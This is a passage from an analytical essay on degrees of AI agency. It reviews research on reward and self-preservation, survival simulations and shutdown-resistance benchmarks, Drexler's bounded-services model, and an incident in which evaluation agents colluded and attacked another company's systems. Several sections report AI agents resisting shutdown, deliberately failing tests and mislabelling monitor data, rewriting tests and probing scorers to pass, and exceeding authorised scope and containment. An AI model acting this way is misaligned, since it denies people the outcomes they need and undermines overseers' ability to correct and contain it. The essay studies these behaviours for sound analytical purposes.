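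Martin and colleagues show that, for an agent that maximises reward, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above zero, an agent that already knows how its environment works avoids any action that is certain to kill it. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

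Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 at every step it stays alive. If value is a weighted average of future rewards, living has a value of 0.6 and death has a value of 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the value of living falls to −0.4 but the value of death stays at 0, so the agent prefers to die. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change what such an agent does, because every option loses the same amount, but here it does because death is not one of the rewarded outcomes. If the designer added death as an explicit state and lowered its reward by 1 too, the agent would again prefer to live.

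A second result is that AIXI, when it has to learn how dangerous its environment is, becomes more and more confident that it is safe, because it only sees histories in which it survived. If the chance of death is 10 per cent at each step, the agent has about a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 steps. Surviving that long is about eight times as likely if there is no danger, so survival is evidence of safety even though the danger has not changed. But if the only danger is a cliff that the agent never jumps off, it learns nothing from surviving about what would happen if it jumped.

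Martin and colleagues warn that the agents people build may behave differently. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards to make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough, but admit that a suicidal agent would pose its own risks. The proof still shows that pursuing reward is not enough to produce self-preservation. The third premise of the coffee argument can fail because stopping serves some goals better than continuing.

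### Survival on a grid

Several research groups have put language-model agents in simulated worlds where they can starve. The best-known example, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), adapts Sugarscape, a classic simulation of simple agents competing for food. The world is a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 1 unit of energy when it stays still and 2 when it moves, gains 50 from a food source, and dies if it runs out. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no goal.

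In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not change.

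In another experiment, an agent was told to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the treasure lay beyond a zone of lethal poison, compliance fell to 33.3 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100 per cent for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Masumori and Ikegami go too far in describing these results as evidence of "genuine survival instincts" learned from human writing. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 8 per cent of the time.

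The prompt was also not neutral, and a language model can recognise a story about survival without being told to survive. The prompt told agents that they could "attack and kill" others to get their energy, listed their descendants and how many steps they had survived, and asked for their "thoughts and feelings". *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) likewise gives its agents no survival tips, but they die when their food runs out.

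The poison test is also ambiguous because the warning said that an agent entering the zone would "die soon", but not whether it would have time to collect the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure might therefore have stayed out too. A better test would compare a version in which the agent could definitely finish the task before dying with one in which it would die first. An agent that avoids the poison only in the second version is protecting the task.

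### Agents that pay for their own computing

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, make survival depend on something closer to a real agent's expenses, the computing it uses to think. Each of five small language models starts with a stock of energy and pays for every token it generates. The price of a call is

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*,

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the size of the model in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost a model of size 4 about 30 units and a model of size 9 about 45. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions of increasing difficulty. An agent that runs out becomes inactive until another agent donates some energy.

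Hansen and colleagues told the agents in the prompt that their primary motivation was to stay active, so getting enough energy to keep running was part of the assigned task. They also gave the agents one of two further goals, to maximise their own energy or to maximise the group's total, and did five runs of 30 rounds under each.

With the selfish goal, no agent donated anything. The three smallest models stayed active throughout every run, while the other two lasted an average of 14 and 5.2 rounds. With the group goal, the agent running Gemma4-E4B used 29 per cent of its actions for donations, mostly to revive the larger models, and ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs. The donations were a poor use of energy because the larger models used more than they earned.

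The agents' self-preservation therefore depended heavily on the other goal in their instructions. In a version where size did not affect the price, no agent ran out of energy and none donated under either goal. Hansen and colleagues also gave agents an easy way to sabotage the jobs on offer. Only one agent used it, four times.

These agents paid for their own computing only within the simulation. The researchers supplied the computers, the models, the paid work and the currency. An inactive agent's weights remained on the computer, so its "death" was more like a pause. The agents that ran the simulated vending business paid a daily fee for the business but did not pay for their own computing, even within the simulation. Dots can buy things, but they spend the user's money and need the user's approval.

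An agent that funded itself outside a simulation would need customers, an account it could spend from, and a way to rent servers. It would still rely on people to build the chips and generate the electricity. It might also support itself only because someone told it to cover its costs, in which case its upkeep would still be part of an assigned task.

### Why agents resist

Other experiments put an agent in an ordinary job and then threaten its position. The largest, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person asks the agent to make a decision about itself. For example, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to report a fault in its own dose checks, knowing that the report will lead to its removal. *SurvAIval* counts it as self-preservation if the agent acts to block, postpone or undo a decision that would shut it down, replace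 it, restrict it or retrain it, even if its reason has nothing to do with its own survival.

Agents did so in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 per cent of those cases the person never got the outcome they needed. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some agents sabotaged their own shutdown, and other work in which agents copied themselves to another server when they expected to be shut down.

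Researchers have proposed four main explanations for such behaviour.

**An ambiguous instruction.** An agent may resist an instruction because it thinks the person would not want the result. Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Many careful employees would hesitate too. In another test, a cost cut would remove either the agent or an ordinary tool, and agents resisted at least as often when the tool would be removed (64 per cent against 51). Some of what the study counts as self-preservation may also be reasonable caution. In 43 per cent of its cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person, which the study counts as delay because the person had already delegated the decision.

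The role a prompt assigns can determine what a model defends. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model first plays a deployed system that faces replacement, then plays the candidate to replace it, with the same performance figures both times. The test counts how often the model recommends keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second. If a model that does this is protecting anything, it is the character the prompt gave it rather than its own weights, since the weights are the same in both roles.

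**Imitation of human text.** People often write about wanting to live, and a language model may continue a threatening scene the way such writing usually does. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that extended prompts increased the language of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, while more constrained prompts reduced it in most of them. It concludes that the models are simulating human talk about survival. But these results only cover what models say, and Zhang and colleagues found that agents' statements matched their actions in only 43 per cent of self-preservation cases. They also found that telling agents the situation was a test reduced the rate of self-preservation only from 68 to 60 per cent, though one might expect agents to stop if they were merely acting out a story.

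When a model protects itself, training may have given it a tendency to do so that persists across situations. Developers can produce something like this tendency. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes further training on example answers that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving. One model trained this way played a university help desk during a move to new accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model recommended keeping itself available and cited its experience with the users' problems. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) connects risky behaviour under threat to a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation.

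Sekatskaya goes further, claiming that current models already value their own preservation. On her functional definition, a system has this value if its active internal states carry out processes that require its present architecture to continue. This condition seems too easy to satisfy, because a payroll program halfway through a calculation also needs its code to stay the same. She also cites evidence that an imminent shutdown notice activates representations of "threat" and "survival" inside a model, but reading about a shipwreck might well activate them too.

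Better evidence comes from the paired scenarios in *SurvAIval*, which keep the decision the same but vary whether the agent itself bears the consequences. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. Agents labelling data to train a lie detector mislabelled deceptive examples more often when the detector would monitor the agents themselves (21 per cent) than when it would monitor another agent or a human employee (7 per cent).

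Failing a test on purpose doesn't obviously help with the task, so these cases don't fit the coffee argument very well unless the agent was trying to remain available for later work. They aren't constitutive self-maintenance either, because the agent's weights don't depend on its activity the way a cell depends on its metabolism. They could come from a learned goal or from imitating a character who wants to survive, and the paired scenarios cannot distinguish between the two. An experimenter could try to tell them apart by giving the same model many different characters, including some who don't mind being replaced, since a learned goal should show up across all of them.

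Zhang and colleagues' other results suggest that more than one explanation is correct. Agents cited their own fate in 37 per cent of self-preservation cases, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. These are only stated reasons, but changes to the scenario affected how often each was given in different ways. In the scenarios designed to test such changes, replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode reduced cases citing the agent's own fate from 10 to 3 per cent of all episodes, while those citing the task stayed at 12 per cent. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases citing the task and did not affect those citing the agent's own fate, as expected from the coffee argument.

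The explanation may also differ between models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced deletion with restriction, the share of episodes in which Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked the outcome fell by 39 percentage points. All eight changes they tried, including this one, had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

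## Whether systems built for bounded tasks stay bounded

An agent that has finished its only task has no reason to resist being switched off. Developers might therefore avoid much of the problem by building AI systems only for tasks that end. This would work only if bounded tasks can together cover everything people want from AI, and if a system built for a bounded task keeps to it.

### Drexler's services model

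The engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the best-known case for this approach, which he calls comprehensive AI services. *AI Services (CAIS)* describes a service as delivering bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation is a standard example, since the job ends when the translated text is delivered. A translator may need to know a great deal of history and chemistry, but this knowledge does not give it a goal beyond the translation.

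The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People value AI for the work it does, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft, and this work divides into bounded tasks.
2. No single task requires every ability, so separate systems can do different tasks.
3. Separate systems can work together on larger jobs, and coordinating them is one more service.
4. Developing a new service is also a service, so the set can grow to cover new kinds of task.
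5. Services could therefore do anything that a single general agent could, and nobody needs to build that agent.

The fourth premise addresses the worry that a fixed set of services could not cope with anything new. A person learns a new skill by changing themselves, but Drexler points out that software can improve in other ways. A company can collect driving experience from a thousand self-driving cars, use it to train a better version centrally, test that version and send it to every car. The fleet gathers experience a thousand times faster than one car would, and no car has to last long or modify itself. Drexler lists continuous existence as necessary for organisms but optional for engineered systems.

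Drexler concludes only that long-lived general agents aren't needed. He expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it, and he accepts that advanced services would make it easier to build. His model is partly a description of how AI development works and partly advice about how it should continue.

### Who coordinates the services?

When a company moves to a new office, separate services can compare leases, book the movers and order an internet connection. But if the lease starts two weeks late, something has to notice that the other dates must change too. A business with no planned end date would need this kind of coordination indefinitely, which seems to call for a long-lived agent.

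Drexler replies that a comprehensive set of services would include one that coordinates the rest. This works well for the office move, because coordinating it is a long-horizon task that ends when the staff are at their new desks. For a continuing business, he would leave strategic decisions to people. He grants that competition can push fast, tactical decisions towards AI, but strategy usually allows time for a person to compare the options that AI systems propose.

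Many decisions fall between those two. Few managers would want to approve every message to a late supplier. A company could instead start a new coordinator each morning and give it yesterday's files. Each coordinator would be short-lived, like the model sessions in Nijkamp and colleagues' ten-day experiment, but the files and the schedule would persist across many objectives. Drexler seems right that no component has to last, but the system as a whole could still run for a long time.

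Drexler argues that a collection of services does not have to amount to one agent. A customer can ask one service to criticise another's proposal, and competing services need not share a goal. He adds that fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt their behaviour to another agent's purposes. But he acknowledges that services might together develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and says that the conditions for avoiding it need more study.

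### The pressure from tools to agents

Another objection is that competition will favour systems that act for themselves. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern contrasts tool AIs, which only compute and leave all actions to people, with agent AIs, which act on their own and learn how to learn. Gwern expects tools to be less intelligent, efficient and valuable because "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". Even diagnosing a faulty engine involves choosing which part to inspect, what to look up and when to stop. A system that makes these choices and learns from the results should have an advantage over one that waits for a person to supply each fact.

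*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. Drexler's distinction between advice designed to be good and advice designed to win acceptance helps with manipulation but not with this problem, because an honest adviser could correctly recommend giving the AI more autonomy.

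*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies also make their systems agentic because users want it. The launch of always-on assistants supports this, but demand varies with the job. People have used spreadsheets for decades without asking for ones that revise the budget on their own.

Gwern and Drexler disagree less than they seem to. Drexler's services include agents that plan and act, so a coding agent is both an agent in Gwern's sense and a service in Drexler's. Gwern gives a reason for tools to become agents, but not for an agent with one task to become one whose work never ends. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later disclaimer in which Drexler says he does not mean to disregard concerns about agents, whose importance is "assumed, not debated".

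The demand for continuity is a bigger problem for the services model. Central learning suits cars because they share roads and rules, but an assistant is useful partly because it knows one particular user. That knowledge takes time to build, and other users' assistants cannot supply it. Drexler could reply that this knowledge belongs in a file that short-lived services consult, but the file and services together would then make up a long-lived assistant. He also describes agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, as a particularly difficult problem. An owner who wants more money may never consider the task finished.

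### One model for many tasks

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which are trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. It reads the report as implying that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. Drexler did predict that an efficient translation system would "never plan a vehicle path", because developers who care about cost would leave out abilities the task doesn't need. Today a single general model can translate a letter, plan a route and write a program.

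Drexler can give up this prediction and keep the rest of his model. He had already argued that broad skills do not bring broad goals. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his retrospective on the report, still presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. A general model can do one narrow job each time a harness calls it.

However, the model's abilities are no longer limited enough to help keep it within the job, so its instructions, its harness and limits on its access to other systems have to do that. Foundation models also weaken one of Drexler's safeguards, in which independent systems check one another's work, because the system proposing a plan and the system criticising it may be copies of the same model.

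### Capable AI without agency

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, go further than Drexler by proposing a capable AI that is not an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would produce theories to explain what it observes and answer questions in terms of probabilities. It could help human researchers, or act as a guardrail that checks what AI agents are about to do.

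Suppose an agent clearing space on a server proposes to delete an archive. A Scientist AI might estimate a 4 per cent chance that this would cause serious harm. If the operator has set a limit of 1 per cent, ordinary software blocks the deletion. The Scientist AI is supposed to have no goal that a higher or lower estimate would serve, so it has no reason to distort its estimate.

A harness could make an agent out of a predictor by repeatedly prompting it for the step most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying out that step. The predictor would be no more agentic than before, but the whole loop would pursue the goal.

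Gwern's argument about competition also applies to the Scientist AI. Scientists have to choose experiments as well as interpret them, and a laboratory where people make every choice may work more slowly than one that lets its AI choose. But if the Scientist AI chooses and carries out the experiments that would teach it most, it has started to act for a purpose.

A guardrail can also miss harm that builds up over many steps. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps, each with an independent 0.2 per cent chance of causing serious harm. Every step passes the 1 per cent limit, but the chance that at least one causes harm is

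1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 0.63.

The guardrail would have to assess whole courses of action, which is harder when several agents each carry out a part. A Scientist AI could still be possible and useful, but these doubts suggest that its safety would depend on what people connect it to and whether they accept its limits when competitors do not. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle and hope to persuade researchers, developers and policymakers to prefer this approach.

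### Four ways a bound can fail

A system that starts out task-bound can go beyond its task in at least four ways. The table uses a coding agent as the example.

| How the bound fails | Example | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator widens the assignment | A developer who used to request single repairs asks the agent to look after the whole project | Return to separate requests |
| The harness adds persistence | An update saves the agent's notes and wakes it every hour | Clear the notes and remove the timer |
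| The system interprets the task broadly | The agent has to make a test pass, so it rewrites the test | Restrict what it can change and check how it got the result |
| Many short-lived agents sustain a longer activity | Each agent leaves instructions that later agents follow | Control what can pass between agents |

A user or a company has to decide to widen a system's assignment or make it persistent, and the model itself may stay the same. These decisions can be gradual. Someone might ask an assistant to book one trip, then to watch fares, then to handle all their travel, without deciding to have a long-lived agent. Drexler suggests restarting systems from a saved checkpoint to control what they retain, but users may not want to lose information that makes the system more useful.

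A narrow objective does not limit how a system achieves it, so the system can interpret its task broadly. For example, if a coding agent is fully rewarded when a test passes and not penalized for rewriting the test, rewriting it is still the easiest solution, even though the objective is narrow. Drexler proposes limiting the objective in space, time and scope, and penalizing resource use and unwanted side effects.

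### OpenAI's evaluation agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills. The assignment was clearly task-bound. Each agent had to break into one program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. It had a limited budget and was supposed to work alone, and its run ended when it submitted an answer.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this.

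The agents' objective stayed narrow even when they attacked another company's computers, because they were still seeking a passing score. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, so they tried to find out how it worked. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer's code or in access to the scorer.

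Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, so "interpreting the task broadly" is a generous description. One noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. A few held back, including one that refused to join. Clearer instructions alone would probably not have stopped the others, since they understood the limit and ignored it.

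The activity also outlasted the agents that began it. About ten hours after one agent set up the main message board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second then organised hundreds of agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to the second agent. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, but agents in the new experiments were communicating again by 8 July. After the period that Wijk and colleagues investigated, another group found the main board and adopted one of its conventions.

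These events count against Drexler's claim that fixed functions cannot adapt to one another. A model with fixed weights can respond to messages from other agents, and the agents used such messages to divide up work, ask for help and veto one another's plans. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack ran the same model, so they were also poorly suited to act as independent checks. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

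Telling the agents where to stop therefore did not work, and the limits that did take effect came from outside. Many runs ended together on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. Even a strict time limit on each agent would not have limited the shared activity as long as new agents could read what earlier ones had left. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to solve the problem.

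The incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary assignments fail. The agents had been told to hack, many had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype not intended for release.

The investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, and about 5 per cent of the agents involved ran the same model. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, so one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* rejects the word "independent". The figures on motives are less certain than the scale of the communication, which is well documented.

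### Was the group maintaining itself?

Some of what the agents did resembled upkeep. They backed up their notes in case their runs were reset, and they checked that shared files were still in place. But they did this to help themselves and other agents get passing scores, so it served their tasks.

Agents also put their own runs at risk. When an experiment could end an agent's run, coordinators recruited agents with little budget left. One agent with a very large budget agreed to stop early, reasoning that its chance of success might already be close to zero. By the coffee robot argument, such an agent has little reason to keep running. But that doesn't explain why it helped the others, which wasn't part of its assignment. An OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that agents may have learned during training to cooperate.

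The group is a better candidate for self-maintenance than any one agent, since it can continue after losing members, as a bacterium survives the loss of individual proteins. But a bacterium makes its own replacements. The group could pass a role from one agent to another, but its new members came from OpenAI's experiments and ran on models and computers that OpenAI supplied. When the runs ended on 12 July, the group lost all eleven agents identified as the attack's main coordinators. Other agents took over some of the organising, but the group did not restart the lost agents, and activity fell sharply.

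This is evidence of a shared activity that depended on agents supplied from outside, judged by López-Díaz and Gershenson's test of whether a system restores its own parts after a disruption. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July. Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems after that, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether any of them tried to keep themselves or the group running.

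## One scale or several dimensions

The agents in OpenAI's evaluation went well beyond their assigned tasks without becoming much more like the bacterium. This makes it harder to treat the range from task-bound to self-maintaining agency as a single scale, on which any two systems could be ranked and one number could give each system's position.

### Five accounts with several dimensions

Researchers often describe degrees of agency in AI systems along several dimensions. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination. Someone who compiles a literature review with a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the text, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. Many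 factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues deny that they have agency.

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2024) gives each system an agency profile, which is its position on five dimensions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades four properties from 0 to 5 to help regulators match oversight to the system. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) first requires a system to affect its environment, pursue goals and keep track of its surroundings. It then grades qualifying systems as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions. Chai and Railton list seven capacities and describe higher levels of agency as "hard to categorize on a single scale".

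| Account | Dimensions | Place of self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification (reaching a goal without instructions on how), directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | None |
| Dung | Goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning, intentionality (acting for reasons) | A bacterium's efforts to stay intact count as minimal goal-directedness |
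| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | A footnote describes the most complex goal systems as having autopoietic features |
| Bent | Environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, autonomy | The discussion of autonomy mentions it, but no grade depends on it |
| Chai and Railton | Representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, autonomy | It helps to explain how agency evolved |

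None of the five makes self-maintenance a dimension. Dung wants an account that can apply to systems of any origin and material. The 2009 definition of agency also allows any material, but it still requires self-maintenance.

Leaving out self-maintenance affects how systems are graded. Dung credits a bacterium that avoids harmful chemicals with minimal goal-directedness, which a chess program also has. Bent rates a robot vacuum cleaner as intermediate on autonomy, partly because it returns to its charger when its battery runs low. This upkeep is an assigned task, but the grades don't distinguish it from a cell making its own parts.

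The accounts also use the word "autonomy" differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Dung considers a system highly autonomous only if it relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.

Some of the dimensions themselves combine separate factors. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy grade depends on how much a system can change and on whether its environment is simulated, physical, or one that it affects only through people. A system with limited powers in the physical world gets a 3, and so does one with greater powers that has to act through people. It is hard to say why these two should get the same grade, and a single scale for agency would need many more such judgements.

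### The Autonomous Agency Scale

Ordered levels look more like a line. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, uses Level 0 for systems that do nothing without direct input, and five levels above it:

1. Responsive systems act only on explicit triggers.
2. Conditioned systems follow preset rules or schedules.
3. Contextual systems adapt to their circumstances within limits.
4. Self-directed systems act from their internal state and set their own sub-goals.
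5. Sovereign systems set and revise their own goals.

Presgraves applies these levels to seven dimensions: thinking without a prompt, persistence over time, use of the environment, social behaviour, creative work, self-awareness and goal formation. Each dimension gets an Active rating for periods when the system is working on something a user started, and an Ambient rating for periods when it is idle. The rater assigns the highest level whose yes-or-no test the evidence meets. For goal formation, an agent that adapts its sub-goals to an assigned objective reaches Level 3, and one that pursues long-term objectives of its own reaches Level 4.

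To reach Level 4 in idle periods, a system must also pass the Idle-Gap Test. The rater looks at what the system does when there are no prompts, scheduled triggers or outside events. If it does nothing, it gets at most Level 3. A timer is allowed if it only supplies computing time and the system's internal state determines what happens next.

This is a better test of initiation than asking whether a product is always on, but it may be too easy to pass. A screen saver that draws each picture by altering the last one seems to pass even though it isn't pursuing anything, because it keeps going without prompts and its timer doesn't determine what it draws.

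Presgraves rated six systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 2.29 on the Active ratings, and ChatGPT averaged 1.57. ChatGPT, which can do overnight research and scheduled tasks, scored higher on the Ambient ratings, averaging 0.86 to Claude Code's 0.57. Neither product is therefore simply more agentic than the other, even on a scale made of levels. Presgraves never combines the two averages and considers the full profile more meaningful than either of them.

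Nobody has validated the scale. Presgraves was the only rater and scored five of the six systems from documents and observed product behaviour. Presgraves also built the sixth, a companion called Airi, which ranked first on both averages. The paper acknowledges all this and adds that the seven dimensions may favour the kinds of system they were designed for.

Airi's result also depends on whether its timer counts as a schedule. Its Ambient average is 3.86, from six ratings of 4 and one of 3. Presgraves accepts that a rater who counts the timer as a schedule would cap the affected ratings at 2. If all six 4s fell to 2, the average would be 2.14, not far above the next system's 1.86.

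### Rating the five cases

The table below rates the five cases on the capacities that separate task-bound from self-maintaining agency. Horizon here means the longest chain of dependent choices the system can complete towards one objective.

| Case | Initiation | Internal state | Outcome revision | Horizon | Constitutive self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Low: a timer starts it, and it never judges whether to run | Low: it reads back last month's totals | None: past results do not change its method | None: it follows fixed steps | None: people maintain its code and computer |
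| Thermostat | Low: a temperature reading triggers a fixed response | Low: it has a set point and a switch position | None: it always responds to a reading in the same way | None: it responds only to the present reading | None: people make and repair it |
| Coding agent | None: it waits for a developer's request | High: it keeps a detailed record of the job | Medium: it changes its plan when tests fail | High: it completes long jobs with many dependent steps | None: it makes neither its model nor its computer |
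| Personal assistant | Medium: a schedule or event wakes it, and it judges whether to act | High: it keeps information about its user across jobs | Medium: it can save a lesson for later jobs | Medium: it follows standing assignments, mostly through short jobs | None: a company maintains its model and servers |
| Bacterium | High: its own metabolism keeps it active | Medium: chemical changes let it compare the present with a few seconds ago | Low: a single cell barely changes its inherited responses | Low: it steers from moment to moment | High: it makes its own membrane and proteins |

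These ratings are judgements, and another rater might move some of them by a step. For example, a rater could count an assistant's revisions to its own procedures as slight self-maintenance and raise the assistant's last rating to Low. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that new tools or added memory can also change a system's ratings.

The choice of columns matters too. The payroll program and the thermostat get identical ratings, although only the thermostat meets the minimal definition of an agent. A column for whether a system acts in a loop with its surroundings would distinguish them.

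### Systems that cannot be ranked

Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency than another overall when it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the assistant has more agency than the thermostat. But the rule doesn't rank the bacterium against the coding agent, because the bacterium is higher on initiation and self-maintenance while the coding agent is higher on the other three.

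Such a rule produces a partial order. Of the ten pairs in the table, it ranks four, ties one and leaves five unranked. It doesn't even rank the coding agent above the payroll program, because the payroll program's timer gives it a small degree of initiation.

Two systems that the rule doesn't rank are not equal. A better memory would leave the coding agent just as far behind the bacterium on self-maintenance, so the rule still wouldn't rank them. If they had been equal overall, any improvement to the coding agent would have put it ahead.

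Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at 3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality, which puts it level with or above the Go program AlphaGo on all four. They give a Waymo self-driving car 4, 4, 4 and 2 on the same dimensions, so it is ahead of Claude on autonomy and efficacy but behind on generality.

Ranking every pair requires deciding how much each dimension counts. Suppose the ratings from None to High are worth 0 to 3 points and every dimension has the same weight. The bacterium then scores 10, the assistant 9 and the coding agent 8. If self-maintenance has less than two thirds the weight of each of the other dimensions, the bacterium ranks below the assistant. If it has less than one third, the bacterium also ranks below the coding agent.

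The number of points each rating is worth is also a choice. If High is worth 5 points instead of 3, the coding agent overtakes the assistant, 12 to 11, with the same ratings. Presgraves concedes that averaging levels has a similar problem, because nobody has shown that the gaps between levels are equal.

People can have good reasons to weight the dimensions differently. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* mentions definitions that require an agent's goals to be in its own interest. Someone who accepts such a definition may give self-maintenance a lot of weight, while a company choosing software to fix its bugs may give it none.

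The same difficulty arises with ordinary words such as "healthy". In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2024) give the example of Bill, who has stronger muscles and bones, and Suzy, who has a better heart. Who is healthier overall depends on how one combines these dimensions. They are inclined to think that one of the two must be at least as healthy as the other, even if it is indeterminate which. On that view, the comparison between the bacterium and the coding agent is vague, and the partial order wrongly leaves them unranked. This makes little difference in practice, because a definite ranking still requires a choice of weights.

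Formal results suggest that there is no neutral way to combine dimensions. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* proves that any procedure for combining people's preferences across several dimensions makes one dimension dominant if it meets conditions like those in the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting.

Another difficulty is that dimensions can have different kinds of scale. One task can take twice as many hours as another, but calling High self-maintenance twice Medium is meaningless. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* discusses a theorem showing that plausible conditions on combining different kinds of scale contradict one another.

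### The case for one scale

The best argument for a single scale is that the capacities support one another. Chai and Railton say their seven capacities form a "functional kind", because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. For instance, a system can't learn from a surprising result unless it had some expectation. Even a sponge larva, which has no real nervous system, can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef.

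Bent likewise notes that memory helps a system learn, and that learning helps it pursue complex goals. Dung thinks the other four dimensions all presuppose some goal-directedness. A robot that chose its movements at random might need no help, but it wouldn't be pursuing anything. If all the capacities rose together, one score would summarise them well, and the choice of weights would rarely change how systems rank.

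There is also a practical argument for a single scale, because regulators need a cut-off to decide which systems require a test or a licence. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limits on agency for particular industries, insurance premiums that depend on agency, and a ceiling for all developers. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a test that converts a profile of purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence into levels, so that oversight can be proportionate.

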